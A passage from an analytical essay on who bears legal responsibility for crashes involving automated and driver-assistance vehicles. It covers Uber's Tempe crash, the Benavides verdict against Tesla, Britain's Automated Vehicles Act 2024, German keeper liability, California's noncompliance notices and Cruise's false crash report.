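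The best-known evidence of what they knew is an email sent on 13 March 2018, five days before the crash. Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing operation, wrote to the head of the self-driving unit, its vice president of software and five other executives and lawyers. The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* (2018) made the email public. Miller warned that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operator's behaviour or the technology. Gizmodo quoted more of it:

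- "A car was damaged nearly every other day in February."
- Uber rarely dismissed operators for repeated bad driving, and several seemed not to have been properly vetted or trained.
- One car had driven along a pavement, and the incident was "essentially ignored" until Miller raised it. At Waymo, where Miller had worked before, it might have grounded the whole fleet for weeks.

Miller also proposed that Uber put a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018), and run far fewer cars, according to TaxiPoint (2018).

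The email would probably satisfy the Čelebići test. Its general warning about badly trained operators called for further inquiry, as reports of violent soldiers would, even though it did not predict that a particular operator would watch television. The proposals also matter because, under the Bemba appeal ruling, a court has to name the measure that was not taken, and Miller had named two.

The managers' best defence is that five days was not long enough to act. The recipients reportedly did not reply, but The Information's sources said Miller's superior had told him the team would look into the problems. A company might reasonably take more than five days to reorganise a test programme, though Uber suspended its own overnight after the crash.

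Uber's records are stronger evidence than the email because they go back further and concern the exact danger. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Managers who find that many offenders through infrequent checks should expect to find more through regular ones. Instead, Uber moved to a single operator per car in the middle of this period. Uber also trained operators to watch for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, so it knew that people did this, yet it used software that did not account for it.

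Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the sequence of events was predictable "except for the exact time and place". That is enough foreseeability for negligence, and a "should have known" test would probably be met too. It is much harder to show that any individual manager was guilty of a crime, because several pieces of evidence are missing:

- **Who read the email, and what they did next.** Čelebići might not require proof of this, but a prosecutor alleging recklessness would need it for each manager.
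- **How often the cars crashed.** Uber's records showed 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. That is hard to square with damage every other day, unless Miller was also counting minor damage or crashes with a human driving.
- **How common phone use was.** Uber recorded the violations it found but not how many checks it made, so nobody can calculate what proportion of operators were breaking the rule.
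- **Who approved the change to one operator.** The NTSB report calls it an operational decision but does not identify who made it or what they knew about the risks.
- **What Polk considered.** The email had been public for almost three months when she cleared Uber, but her letter does not mention it. It does not appear in the NTSB's report either.

A responsible-officer law like the one used against John Park would have made several of these gaps less important, because liability under it depends on a person's authority rather than on what they knew.

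### The moral crumple zone

Vasquez may have been in what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can misattribute responsibility to a human who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation, according to EPIC's summary of Elish's work. This can happen by accident or by design.

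Much of the Tempe case fits. Uber chose the braking delay, switched off Volvo's system and removed the second operator. Vasquez had no say in these decisions, each of which made the car more dependent on her attention. The NTSB also found that research consistently shows people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, and that they are more likely to miss failures when failures are rare. Vasquez had already completed the route 73 times, so she had good reason to expect another uneventful trip.

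Visual Expert, a site about human perception and accidents, argues that the NTSB contradicted itself by describing how badly people supervise automation and then naming Vasquez's inattention as the cause. There is some tension, since the NTSB called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and it is odd to treat typical behaviour as the main cause of a crash when Uber's safety system relied on people behaving otherwise.

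The counterargument is that Vasquez had accepted a paid job whose main purpose was to watch the road. Uber had trained her for at least three weeks, including practice with dummies that stepped into the car's path, and had told her not to use her phone. The Arizona State Law Journal asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation, but an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to act, so Vasquez needed only to be looking at the road during that time.

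Vasquez started a television show before she set off, which is a good reason to reject the claim that she was blameless. That is very different from letting her mind wander after an hour of uneventful driving, and she was punished for taking a risk she could easily have avoided. If she had been looking ahead and had reacted a second too late, a conviction would have been a clear example of a moral crumple zone, because the law would have punished her for an ordinary human limitation.

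But her guilt does not establish whether Uber was innocent. She had accepted a duty to watch the road, and Uber had a separate duty to check that its operators were doing so. The concept of a moral crumple zone therefore explains the outcome for Uber better than it explains Vasquez's conviction. Prosecutors examined what she should have seen through the windscreen, but never publicly explained why it did not matter what her managers should have noticed in the recordings.

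When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had two people in each car and a camera that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. If that system had been in place in March, someone at Uber would probably have found out about the television show long before Vasquez reached Herzberg.

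## Tesla Autopilot and the driver who is told to supervise

Private owners who switch on Tesla's Autopilot have to watch the road, much as Uber's backup driver in Arizona was paid to do, but without pay, training or a manager who can dismiss them. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the human is still the driver. When a Tesla on Autopilot kills someone, the company usually argues that the driver was responsible for supervising the car and failed to do so.

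A federal jury considered this argument in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In August 2025, the jury found the driver 67% responsible for a crash in Florida and Tesla 33% responsible. The resulting judgment requires Tesla to pay $243 million.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

George McGee bought a Tesla Model S in early 2019, partly to help with the 100-mile drive between Boca Raton and Key Largo. On 25 April 2019 he was driving home with Autopilot on while trying to book a flight by phone, according to *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* on the Marquette University Law School Faculty Blog. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but he pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. Then he dropped the phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into two people standing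 beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking". He later accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds at that speed. He also testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that reacting to stop signs was his job.

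Much of the case against Tesla came from the car's records. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pre-trial ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, recounts that the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but neither warned McGee nor braked. McGee had overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator, and the two sides disagreed about whether this had also switched off the emergency braking.

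Autopilot measured the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel to check whether the driver was attentive. A driver who ignored several warnings got a "strikeout", which switched off the automatic steering for the rest of the trip. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. He often got the automatic steering back by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again. On his last drive he had already had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from a second.

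These records resemble the port's unread log of near misses. They show that Tesla could have identified a driver who was not supervising the car, though they do not prove that any employee knew about McGee before the crash. Uber dismissed some of the operators it caught using phones. Tesla could not dismiss a customer, but it could have locked him out of Autopilot for longer.

### The claims that reached the jury

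Benavides's family and Angulo made four claims, and Judge Beth Bloom dismissed two of them before the trial. One alleged a manufacturing defect, and the plaintiffs suggested that mistakes in developing AI software might count as one. This idea is close to Herbosch's proposal about inadequate training data. Bloom rejected the claim because the plaintiffs had no evidence that McGee's car differed from the design Tesla intended. The other alleged that Tesla had negligently misrepresented what Autopilot could do. It failed because Florida law requires the injured person to have relied on the false statement, and neither victim had.

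The two remaining claims concerned Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings. Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a foreseeable way. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and not using that alternative made the product unreasonably unsafe.

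The plaintiffs alleged three design faults. First, Tesla let drivers use automatic steering on two-lane roads like Card Sound Road, although its manual said the feature was only for highways and limited-access roads. The plaintiffs' experts said Cadillac already confined its rival system, Super Cruise, to suitable roads. Second, Tesla's check on drivers was weak. The Marquette University Law School Faculty Blog notes that owners fooled it by wedging an orange or a water bottle in the steering wheel. Third, the car had not braked or sounded an alarm for obstacles it had detected.

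Proving that these faults caused the crash was harder. One of the plaintiffs' experts, Alan Moore, said that locking McGee out of Autopilot for a week after a strikeout would have prevented the crash. Tesla replied that earlier lockouts would have changed the timing of later strikeouts, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been available that day. That objection is fair for strikeouts from previous weeks, but McGee had already had a strikeout on that trip, and an immediate one-week lockout would still have been in force when he reached the junction.

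Nobody can know whether McGee would have reached for the phone if he had been steering. Moore conceded that people run that stop sign without Autopilot. The plaintiffs' other expert, Mary Cummings, had no study showing that Tesla drivers reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers. Bloom sent the claim to the jury anyway, because a defect only has to be a substantial factor in an injury, not the only cause or even the main one.

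On the warnings, Tesla argued that everyone knows it is dangerous not to watch the road. Bloom thought the relevant question was instead whether people would obviously know not to rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision. McGee had called Autopilot a "copilot" and said he understood that it would "avoid crashes". She wrote that a juror could see him as a captain who is responsible for the voyage but trusts the first mate to handle the ship. This distinction matters for every supervised system because people can accept responsibility for a machine and still be wrong about what it will do when they look away.

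The car displayed messages telling drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. Bloom considered these messages instructions rather than warnings because they did not mention injury or death. The owner's manual did mention both, but McGee had not read the relevant pages. In Florida, that would normally defeat a claim about inadequate warnings. Bloom let the jury consider the claim because Tesla supplied the manual only on the car's touchscreen, where Cummings had testified the warnings were hard to find.

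### How the total reached $243 million

Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Electrek (2026). McGee told jurors he had been "potentially too comfortable" with Autopilot. Tesla's accident expert said McGee had overridden it for the last 75 seconds, according to Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025).

The jury set compensation at about $129 million. Tesla has to pay only its 33% share, and McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant. These were against Tesla alone, so McGee's share of the blame did not reduce them.

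| | Jury's figure | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|
| Death of Benavides | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Injuries to Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.6 million |

Punitive damages require far stronger proof than compensation. Under Florida law, plaintiffs suing a carmaker need clear and convincing evidence of a reckless disregard for life "equivalent to manslaughter". Before the trial, Judge Bloom found enough evidence for a jury to consider punitive damages. The NTSB had investigated an earlier fatal Autopilot crash and recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla neither responded nor restricted Autopilot in that way, although the plaintiffs had evidence that it could have.

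On 20 February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Insurance Journal reported that she thought the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida (No. 26-10858). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending, and no decision had been reported by early December 2026.

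The appeal could reduce the award without clearing Tesla. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. Based on the jury's full $129 million in compensation, the cap would be $387 million, and the $200 million in punitive damages would fall within it. Tesla argues that the court should count only the compensation Tesla itself owes, which would limit punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution allows no more in punitive damages than in compensation here, which would reduce the total to about $85 million. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla in July 2026, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. They want the judgment reversed or, failing that, the punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's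 share of the compensation.

### Paying for someone else's recklessness

In its August 2025 request to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". McGee was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator, and Tesla said no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the pedal. It added that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, so punishing the maker would discourage useful inventions.

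The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) objects that the jury in effect required Tesla to add more safety technology because it had already added some. Adding technology can also create risks. A car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind may hit it.

The plaintiffs answered that McGee's carelessness was foreseeable and that Autopilot encouraged it. They relied on findings by the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive while inviting them to trust it. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" was misleading. Tesla had said in an advertisement that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, its chief executive, Elon Musk,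 predicted that human intervention would soon make the cars less safe.

The evidence that Tesla's publicity misled McGee himself is fairly weak. There was no evidence that he saw the advertisement, and he did not think Musk's statements had affected his decision to buy the car. He did say he had probably watched videos about the car's features, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, only 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself, though 7% of all Tesla's customers would be a lot of people.

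Tesla may be right that no 2019 car would have stopped, but this mainly answers the complaint about braking. The other two design faults concern whether Autopilot should have been available to McGee on that road and after so many strikeouts. The Chamber also overlooks why Autopilot might require extra precautions. McGee thought his car would avoid crashes, whereas a driver in an ordinary car has no reason to think it will stop for a junction.

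The punitive damages are more vulnerable on appeal. In February 2025 a Florida appeals court rejected them in a similar case, *Tesla v. Banner*, because Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and met industry standards. Bloom thought *Banner* was different because it was at an earlier stage and the court had no evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, replies that the facts are materially similar. It argues that punitive damages are wrong when a maker met industry standards, took steps to reduce misuse and was less to blame than someone else. Tesla's conduct is hard to describe as close to manslaughter when the jury put two-thirds of the blame on McGee, although a company can be reckless even if someone else behaves worse.

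Tesla's control of the evidence was also a problem, because a carmaker that blames the driver usually holds the best record of what the driver and the car did. Electrek reports that in October 2025 the judge penalised Tesla for "willful" violations after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

### The manslaughter case in California

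Eight months after the Key Largo crash, Kevin Aziz Riad was using Autopilot in a Model S in Gardena, near Los Angeles. The car left a freeway, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing both people inside. Prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter and did not charge Tesla. This was apparently the first US felony case against a driver using a widely sold Level 2 system. Riad pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years of probation.

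A Tesla engineer testified at an early hearing that the car's sensors had detected a hand on the steering wheel, although nobody had pressed the brake in the six minutes before the crash. The testimony illustrates the Florida plaintiffs' complaint, because a driver can keep a hand on the wheel without watching the road.

Riad had a weaker defence available than Uber's backup driver, because he could not argue that Autopilot, a Level 2 system, was driving. Because of his plea, no jury considered whether relying on Autopilot made him less to blame. A criminal court also cannot divide guilt the way the Florida jury divided responsibility. If a driver's gross negligence causes a death, the driver is guilty of the whole offence, even if bad design contributed. A judge can take the manufacturer's role into account only by giving a lighter sentence.

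### Settlements and a new case in 2026

In 2026, Tesla settled at least two lawsuits over deaths, both on confidential terms. One concerned Johna Story, 71, who got out of her car on an Arizona highway in 2023 to direct traffic around crashes caused by sun glare. A Tesla hit and killed her while using Full Self-Driving, a system more capable than Autopilot that the driver still has to supervise. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that her daughter had sued both Tesla and the driver.

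NHTSA is investigating whether the system copes with glare, dust and fog. In crashes the agency reviewed, the system detected that its cameras' view was impaired only immediately before impact. This weakens the argument that a supervising driver can be relied on to step in. The driver should still be watching the road, but glare that impairs the cameras may also impair the driver's vision, and a late alarm leaves almost no time to act.

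The victim in the other settlement was the driver himself, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, who died in 2023 when his Model S hit a fire truck on a California freeway at 70 mph with Autopilot on. His family said Tesla's advertising had led him to think the car would drive itself, and Tesla said he had ignored its warnings. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* reports that Judge Vince Chhabria had called the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading" and cleared the case for a jury trial. Tesla settled in September 2026.

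A newer case shows why courts should check a driver's account. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed through the front wall of a house in Katy, Texas, and killed 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver told the sheriff's office that an automated system had been on. Avila's family sued him and Tesla less than a week later (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). The NTSB has since found that he pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

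That finding helps Tesla considerably but does not decide the lawsuit. McGee had also overridden part of Autopilot, and the jury still held Tesla partly responsible. The Florida case against Tesla was mainly about how Autopilot had affected McGee's attention over three months. Avila's family would need evidence that a design fault or a misleading message led the driver to press the pedal, or that the car should have overridden him.

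### How much responsibility the label moves

Telling drivers to supervise protects Tesla best when the injured person is the driver. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury found that Tesla was not to blame. Marquette University Law School Faculty Blog's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that in most states a driver who was 67% at fault could not recover anything. Florida adopted such a rule only in 2023, so if McGee had died in the 2019 crash, his family could still have recovered a third of their losses from Tesla under the same division of blame.

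The label is a less effective defense against bystanders such as Benavides and Angulo, who never agreed to supervise anything and had no chance to read the manual or switch off Autopilot. They could also cite McGee's 23 strikeouts as evidence that Tesla's instruction to supervise was not working. A maker that restricts its system to suitable roads and locks out inattentive drivers would have a much stronger case for blaming the driver.

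One verdict that is still under appeal cannot establish a general rule, and confidential settlements do not show how a jury would have divided the blame. Florida's legislature could also change the outcome of future cases. A bill to limit the liability of makers of driver-assistance systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can introduce it again.

The label also affects how much victims can collect. If McGee had been a Tesla employee driving for work, vicarious liability would probably have made the company responsible for his carelessness as well as for its own defective product. Tesla would then have owed the full $129 million in compensation. Because he was a customer, Tesla owes $42.6 million and McGee's share is the remaining $86 million. Few private drivers have that much money or insurance, so victims may bear much of the cost when a maker shifts responsibility to the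 driver.

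## Laws that name the responsible party for driverless vehicles

More than six years passed between the crash on Card Sound Road and the verdict that divided the blame for it. A legislature can settle part of such a dispute in advance by deciding who is legally responsible for a vehicle before it goes on the road. Britain gives most of this responsibility to the company that submits the vehicle for approval, Germany to the vehicle's keeper, and California to the manufacturer that holds the permit.

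### Who answers for a British self-driving car

Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary can authorise a self-driving vehicle in Great Britain only if it can travel "safely and legally" with nobody controlling it or watching the road ready to step in. Tesla's Autopilot and Uber's test car, as Uber operated it in 2018, would not qualify because both relied on a human to watch, so the Act would give the people in those cars no special protection.

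Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. The law firm CMS, in its guide *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, expects this to be the manufacturer or developer in most cases. The entity must be competent, of good repute and in good financial standing, so a developer could not easily give the role to a subsidiary with no money.

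A vehicle that travels with nobody in a position to drive, such as a robotaxi, also needs a licensed operator. The operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. If a taxi firm bought driverless cars from a developer, the developer would be responsible for how they drove and the taxi firm for overseeing each trip.

The Act also addresses a problem that arose with the port crane, where a court would have had to invent a state of mind for the machine. A vehicle "commits a traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence by a human in control of it, assuming that nothing can be proved about that human's mental state. Running a red light therefore counts, because prosecutors never have to prove what the driver was thinking, but an offence that requires intention does not.

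The infraction does not make the company guilty of a crime, but it allows the transport secretary to impose several sanctions on the self-driving entity:

- **A compliance notice** orders it to make similar infractions less likely.
- **A redress notice** orders it to put right or compensate for any loss, damage, inconvenience or even "annoyance" to road users.
- **A monetary penalty** can depend on the company's turnover, if regulations provide for that.

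The transport secretary can also suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation after a single infraction. These powers don't require proof that the company was careless, so they are close to strict liability, although the transport secretary can choose not to use them. The developer can't be given any of the three notices if the infraction appears to have been "wholly caused" by the operator breaking its licensing requirements. If both companies contributed, the developer can still be given all three.

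### What the person in the seat still answers for

Some authorised cars will have a "user-in-charge", a person who sits at the controls but is not driving. This person is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. If the car hit a pedestrian while driving itself, prosecutors could not charge the user-in-charge with careless driving for failing to see her, though they might charge a driver who was supervising Autopilot.

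A car may signal that the user must take over by a deadline, and a user who ignores the signal loses the immunity when the deadline passes. But the government has to require that cars give the user enough time to prepare, and that they respond safely if the user does nothing. If a car fails to meet the second requirement and this causes the offence, the user is still immune. This is a sensible way to treat a user who has fallen asleep, because it does not make road safety depend on waking them.

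Users also lose the immunity if they deliberately tamper with the car so that it drives itself outside its approved places or conditions. They remain responsible for their own fitness and qualifications to drive, for where they leave the car, and for unpaid tolls. Users commit a separate offence if they turn on the self-driving feature when a careful person would see that the car is in a dangerous state. If that car kills someone, the maximum sentence is life in prison.

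### A life sentence for going without a licence

The Act's harshest rule for deployers concerns vehicles outside the licensing system. It is a crime to use a vehicle on a road with nobody in a position to control it, or to cause or permit someone else to do so, unless an authorised feature is driving and a licensed operator is overseeing the journey. If the vehicle kills someone during such use, the maximum sentence is again life imprisonment.

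Accused people have a defence if they prove they did not know the relevant facts and "could not reasonably have been expected to know" them. The test resembles the "should have known" standard for military commanders, except that the accused bears the burden of proof. It also doesn't require a crime by another person, because a killing by the machine is enough. A fleet manager who sent out a driverless van without checking whether its operator had a licence could therefore be guilty even if no human intended or foresaw the death.

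A life sentence sounds excessive for what may be carelessness, though judges can give a much shorter one. A fleet manager can also check for a licence before the van leaves the depot, whereas a commander may have no simple way to learn what soldiers are doing in a distant village.

A company that has its licence and authorisation does not commit this offence when its vehicle kills someone. Its main legal risk under the Act comes from what it tells the government.

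### Prison for false or missing safety information

A self-driving entity or licensed operator commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or fails to provide required safety information. Information is relevant if it would affect a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. Prosecutors do not have to show that the company meant to mislead, but the company has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The maximum sentence is five years.

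Parliament added an aggravated offence with a maximum sentence of 14 years in prison. It applies if accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. For example, a developer might leave out of its safety report that its cars sometimes fail to detect cyclists at dusk. If one of the cars later kills a cyclist at dusk, the omission becomes the aggravated offence. The developer has a defence if it can prove that the omission no longer significantly affected the risk, perhaps because it had already fixed the fault.

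Companies cannot go to prison, so the Act makes two groups of people inside them answerable:

| Person | When they are guilty of the company's information offence | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| The individual nominated to be responsible for the information | Whenever the company commits the offence, ignoring any defence of due diligence the company has | They prove that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to prevent it |
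| A senior manager with a significant role in running the company or the relevant activities | If they consented to the offence or connived in it | None is needed, because prosecutors have to prove the consent or connivance |

The aggravated offence applies to any person who has committed the basic one, so its wording appears to cover these individuals too.

The nominated individual's position is much like John Park's at Acme Markets, except that a nominated individual who was careful has a defence. Senior managers get more protection than directors do under health and safety law, which makes directors liable for neglect. This is a weakness because the Act does not require the nominated individual to be senior. Unless regulations add that requirement, a company could nominate a compliance officer who depends on engineers for every figure. The managers who decided how many engineers to hire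 would not be liable as long as they knew nothing about the false report.

These offences could have the same flaw as the Čelebići test, because a company that never studies its near misses has less to disclose. The government can address this by requiring companies to collect information as a condition of authorisation. It can also compel employees and contractors to answer questions, wherever they live. Prosecutors generally cannot use the answers against the person who gave them, except in cases about false information and similar offences. An engineer therefore has a reason to admit a mistake and a strong reason not to lie about it.

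### Waiting for the regulations

Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but much of it still depends on detailed regulations. The transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, which must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain* noted that many provisions were not yet in force and that the government was gathering evidence on them until March 2026. In September 2026, Carrilho wrote on the website Net Zero Compare that the government was aiming for full implementation in 2027.

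Older offences of tampering with vehicles and fitting unsuitable parts now cover software, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Most of the permit scheme for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*). Regulations that reserve certain marketing terms for authorised vehicles will take effect on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*. These regulations address the kind of complaint American plaintiffs have made about the name "Autopilot".

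An older statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation, and Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) describes it as already in force. Under the Act, an automated vehicle's insurer pays people injured in a crash that the vehicle causes while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

### Germany's keeper pays first

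German law had a simpler starting point, because it already made the keeper of any ordinary car strictly liable for injuries and damage caused by its operation. The keeper is usually the person or company that runs the vehicle and bears its costs. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains that the keeper avoids liability only in cases of *force majeure*, an extraordinary outside event. A software fault does not normally qualify, because it is part of the risk of running the car. Victims can claim directly from the keeper's insurer without waiting for engineers to establish why the car crashed.

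German law caps how much a vehicle's keeper owes without fault. Gleiss Lutz's *New legal rules automated driving* reports that Germany doubled the cap for automated cars in 2017. Taylor Wessing's *Insurance law aspects of autonomously driven vehicles* reports that the bill for a 2021 law on driverless vehicles also included doubled caps for them. A victim whose losses exceed the cap needs another basis for the rest of the claim, such as negligence or a defective product.

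The keeper of a driverless vehicle will usually be a business. In its bill for the 2021 law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, the German government did not expect private citizens to be keepers of these vehicles for the foreseeable future. So in practice the liability falls on the deployer, which chooses how many vehicles to run and where to run them within an area the authorities have approved.

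The 2021 law also requires a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate the vehicle from outside and approve manoeuvres it proposes. For instance, if the car stops behind a broken-down lorry, it might propose crossing a solid line, which the supervisor can allow. The car must refuse an instruction that would endanger people. It must report its faults to the supervisor, and stop in the safest available place if it loses the radio connection.

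Simmons & Simmons' *New German draft law on autonomous driving* says that supervisors do not have to watch the vehicle all the time. They mainly have to respond to requests and warnings, which is a much more realistic job than the one Rafaela Vasquez had at Uber.

Supervisors are liable in damages only if they were at fault. After a crash, German law presumes that an ordinary driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise, but the Wissenschaftliche Dienste explain that this presumption does not extend to supervisors. The 2021 bill also required the keeper to insure the supervisor, so the victim has a defendant who can pay, and one mistake is less likely to ruin the supervisor financially.

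Making a vehicle's keeper pay compensation does not settle who would be punished. The motoring club ACE (2023) asked who would be liable for traffic offences, or even crimes, committed by an autonomous vehicle, when German law expects a natural person to have committed them.

Keepers must also accept a full inspection every 90 days and a test drive as part of an extended check before departure. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the digital industry's association, calls the fixed 90-day interval disproportionate because the vehicles continuously diagnose themselves. But a car can report only the faults that its own systems detect, which is a good reason to keep some outside inspection even if 90 days is the wrong interval.

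These rules have been little tested on German roads. By May 2026 neither Level 3 nor Level 4 systems had reached the market in significant numbers, and Mercedes-Benz and BMW had announced that they would drop their Level 3 systems because of high costs and low demand. The studies and companies surveyed by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste mostly attributed the slow start to a lack of internationally harmonised rules. This is weak evidence that the keeper's strict liability was not the main obstacle.

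### A traffic ticket with no fine

California had driverless taxis on its streets before its police had a way to ticket them. The state had always tied traffic citations to drivers, so police forces concluded that they could not ticket a car without one, according to the motoring website Wheelfront. A spokesperson for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles told the Miami Herald that new rules would close this "gap in how moving violations are handled for autonomous vehicles".

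Since 1 July 2026, a police officer in California who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) requires the manufacturer to send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marked the driving as potentially dangerous. A manufacturer that misses the deadline can lose its permit.

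Wheelfront stresses that the notice carries no fine. According to The Washington Times (2026), the DMV investigates, decides what the company has to fix, and can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit if the company doesn't comply. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that the department can limit the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather it drives.

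The lack of a fine is a minor limitation. A few hundred dollars would mean nothing to a large robotaxi company, whereas an order to keep its cars off the road in fog could cost it a great deal. The more serious limitation is that the DMV decides what, if anything, happens after a notice. An injured person still has to bring an ordinary claim to get compensation.

### Why Cruise was in trouble

The Cruise crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 happened before these rules existed. A human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath it, and it then dragged her more than 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

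The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to the road safety regulator NHTSA in a video call but did not mention the dragging. They tried to show a video that included it, but technical problems kept that part from playing. That afternoon, Cruise filed a written report that had to describe events before, during and after the crash, and again left out the dragging. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but never corrected the written account, even in a further report ten days after the crash.

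In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise had accepted responsibility and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. In return, prosecutors deferred the case for three years and can revive it if Cruise breaks the agreement. According to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*, NHTSA had already fined the company $1.5 million for incomplete reporting, and Cruise had lost its state permit.

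The criminal charge concerned Cruise's account of the crash, not how its car had driven. This does not prove that the driving was beyond the reach of criminal law, because the charge was federal and injuring a pedestrian is normally a state matter. Still, the result is what the earlier cases suggest. Prosecutors could charge the backup driver in Uber's car, but Cruise's car had nobody in it, so the clearest human wrongdoing was by the employees who left the worst part of the crash out of a report they wrote the next day.

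The reporting offence mattered because NHTSA needed to know that a car could fail to detect a person trapped beneath it, a fault that put other people at risk. But admitting the offence does not establish whether Cruise should have foreseen the dragging or tested for it, which is probably what the injured woman would most want a court to decide.

Under Britain's Act, the same report would probably be an offence even without proof that Cruise meant to obstruct the regulator. The 14-year offence would not apply to the woman's injuries because the false report came after them. It could apply only if the missing information concealed a continuing risk and the same kind of accident later harmed someone else.

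### Operators with too much to watch

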